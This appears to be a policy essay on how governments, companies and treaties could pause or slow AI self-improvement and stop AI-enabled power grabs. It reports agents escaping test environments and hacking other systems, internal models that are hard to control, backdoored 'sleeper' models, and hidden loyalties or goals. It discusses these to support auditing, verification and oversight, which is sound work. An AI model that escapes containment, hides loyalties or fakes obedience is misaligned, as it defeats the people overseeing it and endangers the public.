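Some of Astra's training continued under tighter controls while many other workloads stayed paused. By September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI can say it kept its word because it specified safeguards, but it wrote them while it was already deciding whether the model met them. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that some safety experts thought the Hugging Face agents might already have crossed the Critical threshold.

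Anthropic delayed its next model even though it had dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI still had a promise to halt, but it halted only in part. Managers' judgment at the time seems to have had more effect than the wording of a framework. OpenAI is now rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

California can fine a large developer for breaking the safety framework it has published under SB 53. But a company can write a document just to comply with that law and keep its other commitments in a separate, voluntary one. OpenAI (2026) did this in May, leaving the practices that go beyond legal requirements in its Preparedness Framework. California probably can't enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

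Some of the companies' own staff doubt that these arrangements are enough. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

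### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that could in principle overrule its managers. The Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. According to Fortune's October 2026 article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, once the company goes public, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company would carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except that board majority. The founders would lose this control if fewer than three of them remained in the holding company for 90 days.

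Suppose Amodei, the chief executive, wanted a model to start building its successor, and the trustees thought this was unsafe. Under the company's policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. The trustees could demand an outside review, but the reviewers would have 30 days to comment. The decision needs approval from the trustees and the board only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Otherwise, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected that the board should stop the project or dismiss Amodei. If those directors refused, the trustees would need to replace them, and by then the model might have finished building its successor.

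Public shareholders could not overrule anybody, which helps protect safety because they could not force the company to speed up. But the trustees' power is less secure than it looks. Under terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. If those terms still apply and the founders' share counts towards that majority, the founders could block such a change but could not make one alone. The trustees' power would then be least secure when they disagreed with the founders, which is also when they would most need protection.

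### A ban in American law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to take the decision away from companies. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would outlaw developing or deploying superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a way to review models. The agency would monitor models at every stage, including before release, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how much support the bill would get when the sponsors announced it in September 2026. It has not become law.

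The bill's weakest part is its definition. It counts a system as superintelligent if it matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Chatbots that more than a billion people use arguably meet that test already, as *Reason* magazine complained in November 2026 in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The second half of the definition is closer to the danger, since it covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. But nobody can safely test for that ability directly, so prosecutors and companies would argue over indirect evidence.

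Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress, according to the same article. This is a better approach because it targets the process that could advance faster than the law and leaves most uses of AI alone. It would still need careful drafting to avoid banning routine work. Engineers have long used software to tune the settings of AI models, and a programmer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in training code is using AI to build better AI. Congress could exclude these cases with a more specific rule, such as one that bars AI systems from starting training runs above a stated amount of compute without a named person's approval. A company could get around that rule by having someone approve everything without reading it, so the rule would need the kind of checks on human reviewers that airports use on baggage screeners.

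Sanders has also proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that would ban the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Inspectors could easily check compliance, because a building site is hard to hide. But existing data centres would keep running, and companies could still improve their software on the chips they have. The moratorium would therefore do more against an intelligence explosion that needed ever more compute than against one driven by software alone.

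### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission comes closest to having a working power to stop a company. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, demand safety measures, impose fines, and restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

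The companies may have a defence. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Act does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, and its preamble exempts purely internal use only if people's rights are unaffected. The better argument seems to be that agents that break into another company's computers are operating in real-world conditions, whatever their developer intended, though no court has ruled on this. That argument would be harder to make against a company whose agents stayed on its own systems and built a better model.

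Even if the Commission wins, its main power is to restrict a company's access to European customers, and it can't shut down a data centre in Texas. Losing that access is a serious threat to a company that depends on sales. The threat would weaken if AI research became so valuable that a company preferred to keep its best model, and the compute to run it, for itself.

### The cost of waiting and the risk of favouritism

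Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that people could get almost everything they want from AI tools that stay under human control, and that compute caps could prevent superintelligence without restricting those tools. It acknowledges that some cures would take longer, which it calls "a real cost". But people who wait can still build a superintelligence later, and rushing could lead to a mistake they can't undo.

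A pause would do great harm, because people who die during it never see the cures. About 60 million people die each year out of more than eight billion, or roughly 0.7%. If superintelligent AI prevented every one of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would cause as many deaths, on average, as a 0.7% chance of killing everyone alive. Even on that assumption, a year's pause would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A pause in which companies did nothing to make their models safer would not be worth it, so there is good reason to tie a pause to specific work on safeguards.

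The worry about favouritism is harder to answer, because governments have abused this kind of power before. In 1972 President Nixon, angry at the Washington Post's reporting on Watergate, predicted on tape that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. His associates were among those who then challenged the licences of its Florida stations. The Post kept them, but its share price fell by about half. A president who could halt AI training could do far more damage to a company, because a few weeks' delay might put a rival permanently ahead.

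Several rules would make a stop order harder to abuse. It could apply to every developer above the same level of compute or capability, expire after 30 days unless a court renewed it, and include published reasons that developers could challenge at once. Officials could still write a neutral-looking rule that applied to only one company, so judges would need to see the same technical evidence as the regulator. The order should also bind laboratories that work for the government. Otherwise a president could stop every private developer while the army's own AI kept improving.

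## Could rival companies and states agree to hold back?

A government can stop its own AI laboratories but not a rival's. Companies have the same problem with their competitors, and both governments and companies give it as a reason to keep going. Conitzer tested this reasoning with a simple game and found that it holds only in some cases. The game also helps show when an agreement would need penalties and when reliable information would be enough.

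### Going ahead or holding back

In Conitzer's model, two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts it gains 1 but causes expected damage r to each player, including itself. (This r is unrelated to the returns to research effort in the growth models.) Conitzer first assumes that the risks are additive, so if both players start, each suffers expected damage of 2r.

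| | B goes ahead | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes ahead** | 1 − 2r each | A 1 − r, B −r |
| **A holds back** | A −r, B 1 − r | 0 each |

If B goes ahead, A gets 1 − 2r by going ahead and −r by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 1 − r by going ahead and 0 by holding back. Either way, A gets 1 − r more by going ahead, so A does better by going ahead when r is below 1 and by holding back when r is above 1. But if both go ahead, each gets 1 − 2r, and when r is above 1/2 that is less than the 0 each would get if both held back.

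| | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go ahead | 1/2 each | −1/2 each | −2 each |
| Only A goes ahead | A 3/4, B −1/4 | A 1/4, B −3/4 | A −1/2, B −3/2 |
| Neither goes ahead | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Best choice for each player | Go ahead | Go ahead | Hold back |

When r is below 1/2, both players go ahead and both gain. When r is above 1, each player should hold back whatever the other does, because a player loses more than it gains by starting the process. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one between humans and AIs, only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Both players then go ahead and both lose.

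Conitzer then assumes that the risks don't add up at all. Perhaps self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, whoever starts it, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no danger. With r at 3/2, the payoffs are:

| | B goes ahead | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes ahead** | −1/2 each | A −1/2, B −3/2 |
| **A holds back** | A −3/2, B −1/2 | 0 each |

A should hold back if it expects B to hold back, and go ahead if it expects B to go ahead, because in that case the danger exists anyway and A might as well have the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither leaves to chase a hare. The game is a Stag Hunt whenever r is above 1. When r is below 1, both players go ahead and both gain.

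Conitzer compares the players to neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be so flammable that one candle could burn it down. If one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the other loses nothing by lighting some too. Conitzer finds it odd that sensible people would both light candles in such a house, and suggests that they might drift into it because they had always lit small candles and then only large ones were on sale. AI companies may likewise expect everyone to pursue self-improvement because everyone pursued weaker AI.

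### Enforcement or assurance

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with r at 3/4, a player that knows its rival is holding back still gains 1/4 by going ahead. Inspections alone would not stop that player from cheating. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be more than 1/2 for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

In the Stag Hunt, nobody gains by cheating on a rival that is holding back, so each player needs only enough assurance that its rival will hold back too. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival does the same is greater than 1/r. A player has to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival if r is 3/2, but only more than 10% sure if r is 10. Players who fear self-improvement more have a higher r, so they need less assurance.

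Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. If a second process added half as much damage as the first, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1 and a Stag Hunt for r between 1 and 2. For r above 2, each player should hold back whatever the other does. States don't know which game they are in, so an agreement should provide both assurance and penalties.

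The model assumes two equal players who each choose once, but in reality there are several unequal players who can watch each other and change course. It also assumes that a rival's success neither helps nor harms a player. Conitzer says this assumption doesn't affect the argument, and it doesn't change either player's best choice. But if a rival's success reduced a player's payoff by 1/2, as a military defeat might, the Prisoner's Dilemma would begin at r = 1/4.

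The model's most important omission may be that players can disagree about r. Suppose the risks add up, and one government believes r is 1/4 while another believes it is 3/2. The first will go ahead whatever inspectors tell it about the second. Better evidence about the danger would do more to change its mind than better inspections. Conitzer thinks nobody yet understands the risks well enough to call self-improvement safe.

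### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This offer suits a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is each player's best choice only if the others cooperate. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic could pause alone at once, but it argued that this would mostly change which company was in front.

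Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) repeats the complaint that the timing suited a company about to sell shares. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and five days after making the offer it released two more powerful models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not signed the 2023 open letter asking all laboratories to pause for six months. The commentary also reports industry analyst Holger Mueller's suspicion that Anthropic might want to freeze the market while it was ahead.

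The conditions on Anthropic's offer to pause would protect its rivals from a trick, because Anthropic would have to stop too and let them check. The offer could still be a bluff, since a conditional offer is easy to make while nobody can meet its conditions, and Anthropic said only that it "expected" to pause. A rival that suspected a bluff could test the offer by helping to build the means of checking. Anthropic has since delayed its next model without waiting for a deal, which is some evidence that the offer is sincere.

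The doubts about feasibility are more serious. Fudan University points out that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source projects also work on AI, and that several generations of models could come and go while diplomats negotiated. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein supports the warning but notes that Anthropic never mentions China. Goldstein thinks a global pause is impossible without Beijing, which is determined to erase the American lead in compute. OpenAI had argued that elected governments, not any single company, should decide how fast AI advances. That is a fair objection to companies making the rules, but a government would need the same means of checking.

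### The antitrust problem

An agreement among companies might also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a deal to delay better products could be one, even if the motive were safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association argued that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court would not accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

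Even a public offer carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive told investors the terms on which it would stop undercutting its only rival. Anthropic's offer has a similar form, though a court would probably treat a plan to prevent a catastrophe differently from one to raise prices.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers treat public support for slowing AI by the companies' leaders as an unlawful agreement. The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, because companies may lawfully reach the same view separately. A company that slows down on its own, as Anthropic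 did, faces less legal risk.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

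Antitrust guidance would help companies share test results or incident reports, but they would want firmer protection for a joint pause. Congress could order the pause by law, since companies that obey a law are not making a deal with one another. A president could act sooner under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the Covid pandemic. Officials who attended the talks could also object if large companies used a safety agreement to shut out smaller ones.

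### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would check that a country uses its declared AI chips as it says it does, and look for chips it has not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification that could do both.

| Layer | What inspectors observe | How cheating would show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
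| Security features inside AI chips | Records that the chips keep of their work | The records don't match the declared work | Secure designs that both sides have vetted, and a way to confirm that a chip matches its design |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The traffic doesn't fit the declared work | Suitable taps, and software that can recognise disguised work |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and other physical signs | The declared work doesn't account for all the computing | Tamper-proof casings, better estimates of normal power use and tests for faked records |
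| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Somebody reports the breach | Evidence of how well they work when only a few loyal people know the secret |
| Interviews | What employees say under questioning | Their accounts conflict | A reliable way to catch practised liars |
| Spying | Messages, computer systems and human sources | Signs of a hidden project | Evidence that a government can show to others without exposing its sources |

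Suppose a company declares that it used 10,000 chips for a month to answer customers' questions. Power meter readings suggest that the chips ran at full capacity for 30 days, but the company's log accounts for only 22. The inspectors would then ask what the company used the chips for during the other eight days.

A cheat could fill the gap with false entries. Inspectors could catch this by rerunning a random sample of the log on computers they trust and comparing the results. If one entry in 20 were false, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one false entry. If one in 1,000 were false, the chance would be about 10%. So sampling is much more likely to catch a large diversion of compute than a small one. It also fails if the cheat can produce false entries that pass the rerun, a problem Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

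Companies and armies will not hand their models and data to a rival's inspectors. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way around this:

1. While a model trains, the chips or devices on the network compute a short code from the data. If anybody later changes the data, the code no longer matches.
2. The developer sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
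3. Computers there confirm that the data match the code.
4. They run the inspecting country's tests, which that country can also keep secret.
5. Only the results leave the building.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce these codes. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take years to spread. They think states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious work. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then.

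Five years may be too long, because OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Work on verification would therefore have to begin well before any treaty. States could start whistleblower programmes and interviews much sooner, because neither needs new technology. Both would be weakest in a country that punishes whistleblowers, and Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect informants from their own governments.

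A rule against self-improvement would be harder to check than a cap on the size of training runs. An agent that improves a company's training code may use power in much the same way as one that repairs a customer's website, so inspectors would need records from the chips or the network to tell what the agents were doing. Baker and colleagues' methods also cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so smaller projects could escape notice.

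Even perfect inspections would show only whether everyone had kept the rule, not whether the rule was adequate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for a rule that might be better, which is to require international approval of the evidence that a system is safe. It uses the stand-in because AI safety is still too poorly understood to spell out the other rule. The red lines that Volker Türk wants states to agree on would be hard to spell out for the same reason.

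### What missile inspectors could count

Anthropic and Harack et al. both cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, inspected each other's bases and, by 1991, had watched each other destroy 2,692 missiles. American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left it. They could X-ray some containers, because a permitted missile looked much like a banned one.

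Inspectors at a chip factory could do a similar job by counting the chips that leave and following them to registered data centres. But the missile treaty banned a whole class of weapon, so a single missile in the wrong place proved a breach. An AI agreement would probably let countries keep millions of chips and restrict what they did with them, so inspectors would have to check how each large group of chips was used. They also couldn't detect that a model had been copied by looking for a missing one, because copying leaves the original in place.

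The treaty also shows that verification can't force a country to comply. Routine inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it. The United States was convinced of the breach but couldn't make Russia stop, and after five years of argument it withdrew in 2019.

The treaty took six years to negotiate, with a long interruption, and drew on earlier arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends that states build an incomplete system now so they don't have to start from nothing in a crisis. The system would include legal powers and precedents that let states close the gaps quickly once they have the political will.

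### Stop, or slow down?

The most restrictive design is a treaty to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track chips, and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely.

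The ban on research addresses a serious problem, which is that AI development may come to need too few chips for inspectors to find. If the compute needed for a given model fell to a third each year, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. Inspectors can find a building that holds 100,000 chips, but 400 fit in one room. Slowing the research would slow this decline, but it would also mean policing what scientists study and tell one another. The paper accepts that its treaty would give up some benefits of AI, end the United States' lead and risk leaking secrets, but argues that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

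The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) sets out a scenario called "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China slow the AI race instead of halting it. They agree to forbid rapid intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal would work. Both countries would supervise the factories that make AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records and power use, and move them to registered data centres that each side could audit. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s, they would pause at the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment.

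The plan's designers assume that each side will cheat as much as it can. They estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. The plan depends heavily on this estimate. If a country had ten million AI chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, more than xAI's Colossus data centre had when it opened in 2024. If better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion, those chips might be enough to start one in much less than a decade. The plan would also require companies to publish their frontier research, which a secret project could read. The designers expect the open projects to stay ahead anyway because they would have far more chips.

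In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that monitoring can reveal a breach but can't give a state a reason to stay in the deal as leaders and the balance of power change. He adds that the two sides would still have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and each other's first declarations. The end of the missile treaty supports his argument.

If the deal between the US and China collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more chips than when they signed it and could race faster than before. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes two ways to make leaving the deal less attractive. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or each could build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without bombing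 the owner's territory. For example, American centres might go in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A country that broke the deal would then lose most of what it had built since signing.

Such a switch would provide the enforcement that a Prisoner's Dilemma requires, but each government would have to give its main rival power over a large part of its economy. A false alarm or a hacked switch could also destroy data centres when nobody had cheated. Baker and colleagues suggest that enforcement devices should act only when several parties approve, which would reduce this danger but give a cheater more time.

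Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo himself sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones, so an American slowdown would slow China too. If he is right, the first country to hold back would risk less than Conitzer's model implies.

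One reader told the AI Futures Project in an online discussion that even this plan was too loose, because researchers free to share ideas might find a method that needs little compute. The project replied that restricting speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe. Both are probably right, so a government would have to weigh the risk of a few laboratories sharing a secret against the risk of making a dangerous idea available to everyone.

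### Threatening sabotage

States might restrain each other without a formal agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by hacking it and in the extreme by bombing its data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter states from trying. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

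In Conitzer's terms, the threat of sabotage is a penalty for going ahead. It needs no treaty or trust, and it could begin sooner than any inspection system. But an intelligence explosion might be harder to detect than a nuclear attack, because satellites might not show any sign of it. So a rival might attack too late, or attack a project that was doing nothing dangerous. Destroying one data centre might also achieve little once a company had copied its best model to several places.

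An attack can also make the target more determined. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a much worse conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce these dangers by making clear in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries decide whether and how to deter others from scaling up automated AI research, and run war games to rehearse an intelligence explosion. They also recommend that countries share reports of AI incidents and agree on early-warning signs. These steps would make a mistaken attack less likely, but states still would not know whether their rivals were cheating, so deterrence too would work better with inspections.

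### A pause agreed in advance

A more modest proposal puts off most of the bargaining. The United States would promise now to pause frontier development for one month once an intelligence explosion appeared to be starting. An expert panel would decide when that had happened, using AI test scores, investment and economic data. During the month, governments would meet to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, space resources and the protection of democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

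Without such a promise, AI progress might speed up a little each month, with no obvious moment for politicians to act. The panel's decision would create that moment. Governments would also know more by then and could use better AI to help them negotiate. Whoever was more than a month ahead of their rivals would still be ahead when the pause ended.

Under this proposal, the United States might still break its promise once it expected to win, or ignore the treaties afterwards. According to the proposal, pausing would give rivals less reason to steal American models, cut off supplies or attack, and the treaties could include their own guarantees. But an inspection treaty is of little use if the devices it relies on don't exist yet. The panel might also argue for weeks while AI advanced rapidly, so this pause too should start automatically, and end early if the panel finds a false alarm.

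A month would also be far too short for Chinese and American officials to begin learning how the other side thinks about AI. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, and the Brookings Institution in Washington have started some of that work, holding 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since 2019 and working on shared definitions of technical terms. The American think tank IFP wants the two governments to use their official AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Engineers in both countries could test verification tools that both sides could trust, such as power meters and network taps, without either country having to slow its AI development.

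## How could a few people be stopped from using such an AI to take power?

An agreement between the United States and China could slow AI development in both countries and still leave a president, a general or a chief executive free to use AI against their own people. Until now, nobody has been able to take over a country alone. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and 190 members of parliament got inside and voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

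Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse to cooperate. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check on a ruler's power. If AI systems could do all those jobs, a ruler would no longer need anyone's support and could replace striking workers and, later, the allies who had helped. The argument assumes AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design. Much of it also assumes that armies and governments have deployed such AI on a scale far beyond their current use of AI.

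### Loyalty, secrecy and access

The most obvious danger is an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. A developer can train obedience into every copy of an AI system, while a commander has to earn or compel it from human soldiers. This danger could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a hostile rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Self-improvement makes such haste more likely, because AI systems doing research could produce better weapons so quickly that an army would fear falling behind if it stopped to test its own systems.

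An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its buyer while working for somebody else. Researchers have already built simple versions. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. Giving a leading model a sophisticated hidden loyalty would take a lot of technical work today, and colleagues would probably notice. But if AI did the research, an executive might need no human help, and few people would be watching. A model with a hidden loyalty could then pass it on to the models it helped to build, including some that an army later bought.

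The remaining danger is that a few people could have the best AI to themselves. An AI that gives brilliant strategic advice is much less dangerous when everybody's opponents have one too. But the gap between the models a company uses internally and the ones it has released seems modest now and could become enormous. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, people inside a company that held back a model for six months would have a lead over the public equal to five years of progress at today's pace. Human researchers need the best models to do their jobs, but a company that replaced those researchers could restrict access even within the company, to a handful of executives or officials.

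Each of these dangers makes the others worse. An AI that openly obeyed a chief executive could help give its successors hidden loyalties, and auditors without equally good AI might never find them. The plotters could also lose power to their own AI if it had only pretended to be loyal while helping them take over.

Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but thinks countermeasures could make it very low if work on them starts now. This is three researchers' judgement, with no past cases to check it against. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says military coups are very rare in established democracies. Elected leaders who remove the checks on their own power one by one are a more familiar problem. Venezuela went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state this way without AI. Davidson expects AI to make this kind of takeover more plausible,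 because such leaders still depend on supporters with some scruples.

### What each protection would do

The main proposals deal with different parts of the problem.

| Protection | Danger it mainly addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model specifications that forbid help with illegitimate power | AI loyal to one leader | A developer can train another model without the rule |
| Independent audits for hidden loyalties | Hidden loyalties | The auditors' AI may be weaker than the company's |
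| Security that binds senior executives too | Hidden loyalties and exclusive access | Executives can drop it on the grounds that it slows research |
| Access shared among several institutions | Exclusive access | More people could leak or misuse dangerous abilities |
| Military systems bought from several suppliers | Hidden loyalties | The suppliers may all depend on one developer's AI |
| No single person in command of enough military systems | AI loyal to one leader | Leaders may suspend the rule in a war |

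An audit of company practice could miss a hidden loyalty, so auditors also need to examine the model itself. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question it, failed. This supports Forethought's view that auditors need access to a model's inner workings and training data, and ideally to the code and records behind them. The exercise is much weaker evidence that auditors could find a loyalty that a more capable AI was trying to hide.

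Companies design much of their security to stop hackers and ordinary employees, but Forethought wants it to stop the chief executive as well. Several people would have to approve access to any model without safeguards, different teams would control different stages of development, and more than one person would review all the code. The company could also compute a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places to reveal any later tampering. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty added during training, so the company would need the other measures too.

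AI systems that do research could also refuse to help anyone create a hidden loyalty. But Anthropic's researchers created a hidden goal for a good reason, and an AI might not be able to tell such researchers from people plotting to take power. Forethought suggests that the AI could require several people to approve such work, or that the company could log the work and compare it with each person's official duties.

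How widely a company should share its AI depends on what the AI can do. Forethought would make strategic advice available to the public if possible, and otherwise to employees, auditors and politicians from all major parties. AI that finds flaws in computer systems would go first to the people who protect critical systems. Only a few people would use AI for weapons research, but several government bodies would oversee them. Sharing increases the risk that a terrorist or foreign spy gets hold of something dangerous. But giving access to four or five trusted institutions instead of one ends the monopoly and probably adds little to that risk.

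Buying military systems from several suppliers limits the damage that one hidden loyalty could do, provided the suppliers are independent. Suppose five firms each supplied a fifth of an army's robots, but three designed theirs with the same developer's AI. A hidden loyalty in that AI could spread to 60% of the robots.

Davidson argues that even a tenth of the forces might be enough to seize power if the rest did nothing. Human armies have a similar weakness. In *Seizing Power*, which Davidson cites, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly side with whoever they expect to win. So even if most military AI systems refuse to take part, somebody must be able to stop the ones that take part.

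Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons a simple off-switch that people control and does not depend on the AI's cooperation. Large groups of weapons would act only if several officers approved, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. A more speculative idea is to ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. This looks like one of the best rules on the list because it is easy to understand and hard to reinterpret, and it would leave the use of force at home to human soldiers, who can hold back as they did in Seoul.

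### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In a model specification, a developer states how its model should behave and whom it should obey. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, then OpenAI's other rules and messages, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then those from users. The root rules forbid the model from breaking the law and contributing to catastrophes, among other things. Even OpenAI's own messages to a running model cannot override them. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

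The October 2025 edition also contains red lines. OpenAI promises not to let anybody use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes, and it says humanity should control how AI is used. These promises appear before the direct instructions to the model, in an overview that OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers. The company revises the document from time to time and issued another edition in August 2026.

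Anthropic's specification, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), deals with seizures of power more directly. Much like Forethought, it reasons that taking power has always required many people's cooperation, so Claude should be able to refuse as those people could. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, calls the document the most sophisticated of its kind and highlights a clause under which Claude should refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the person gaining power is using a fair process and acting openly, and whether courts, elections and the press can still hold them to account.

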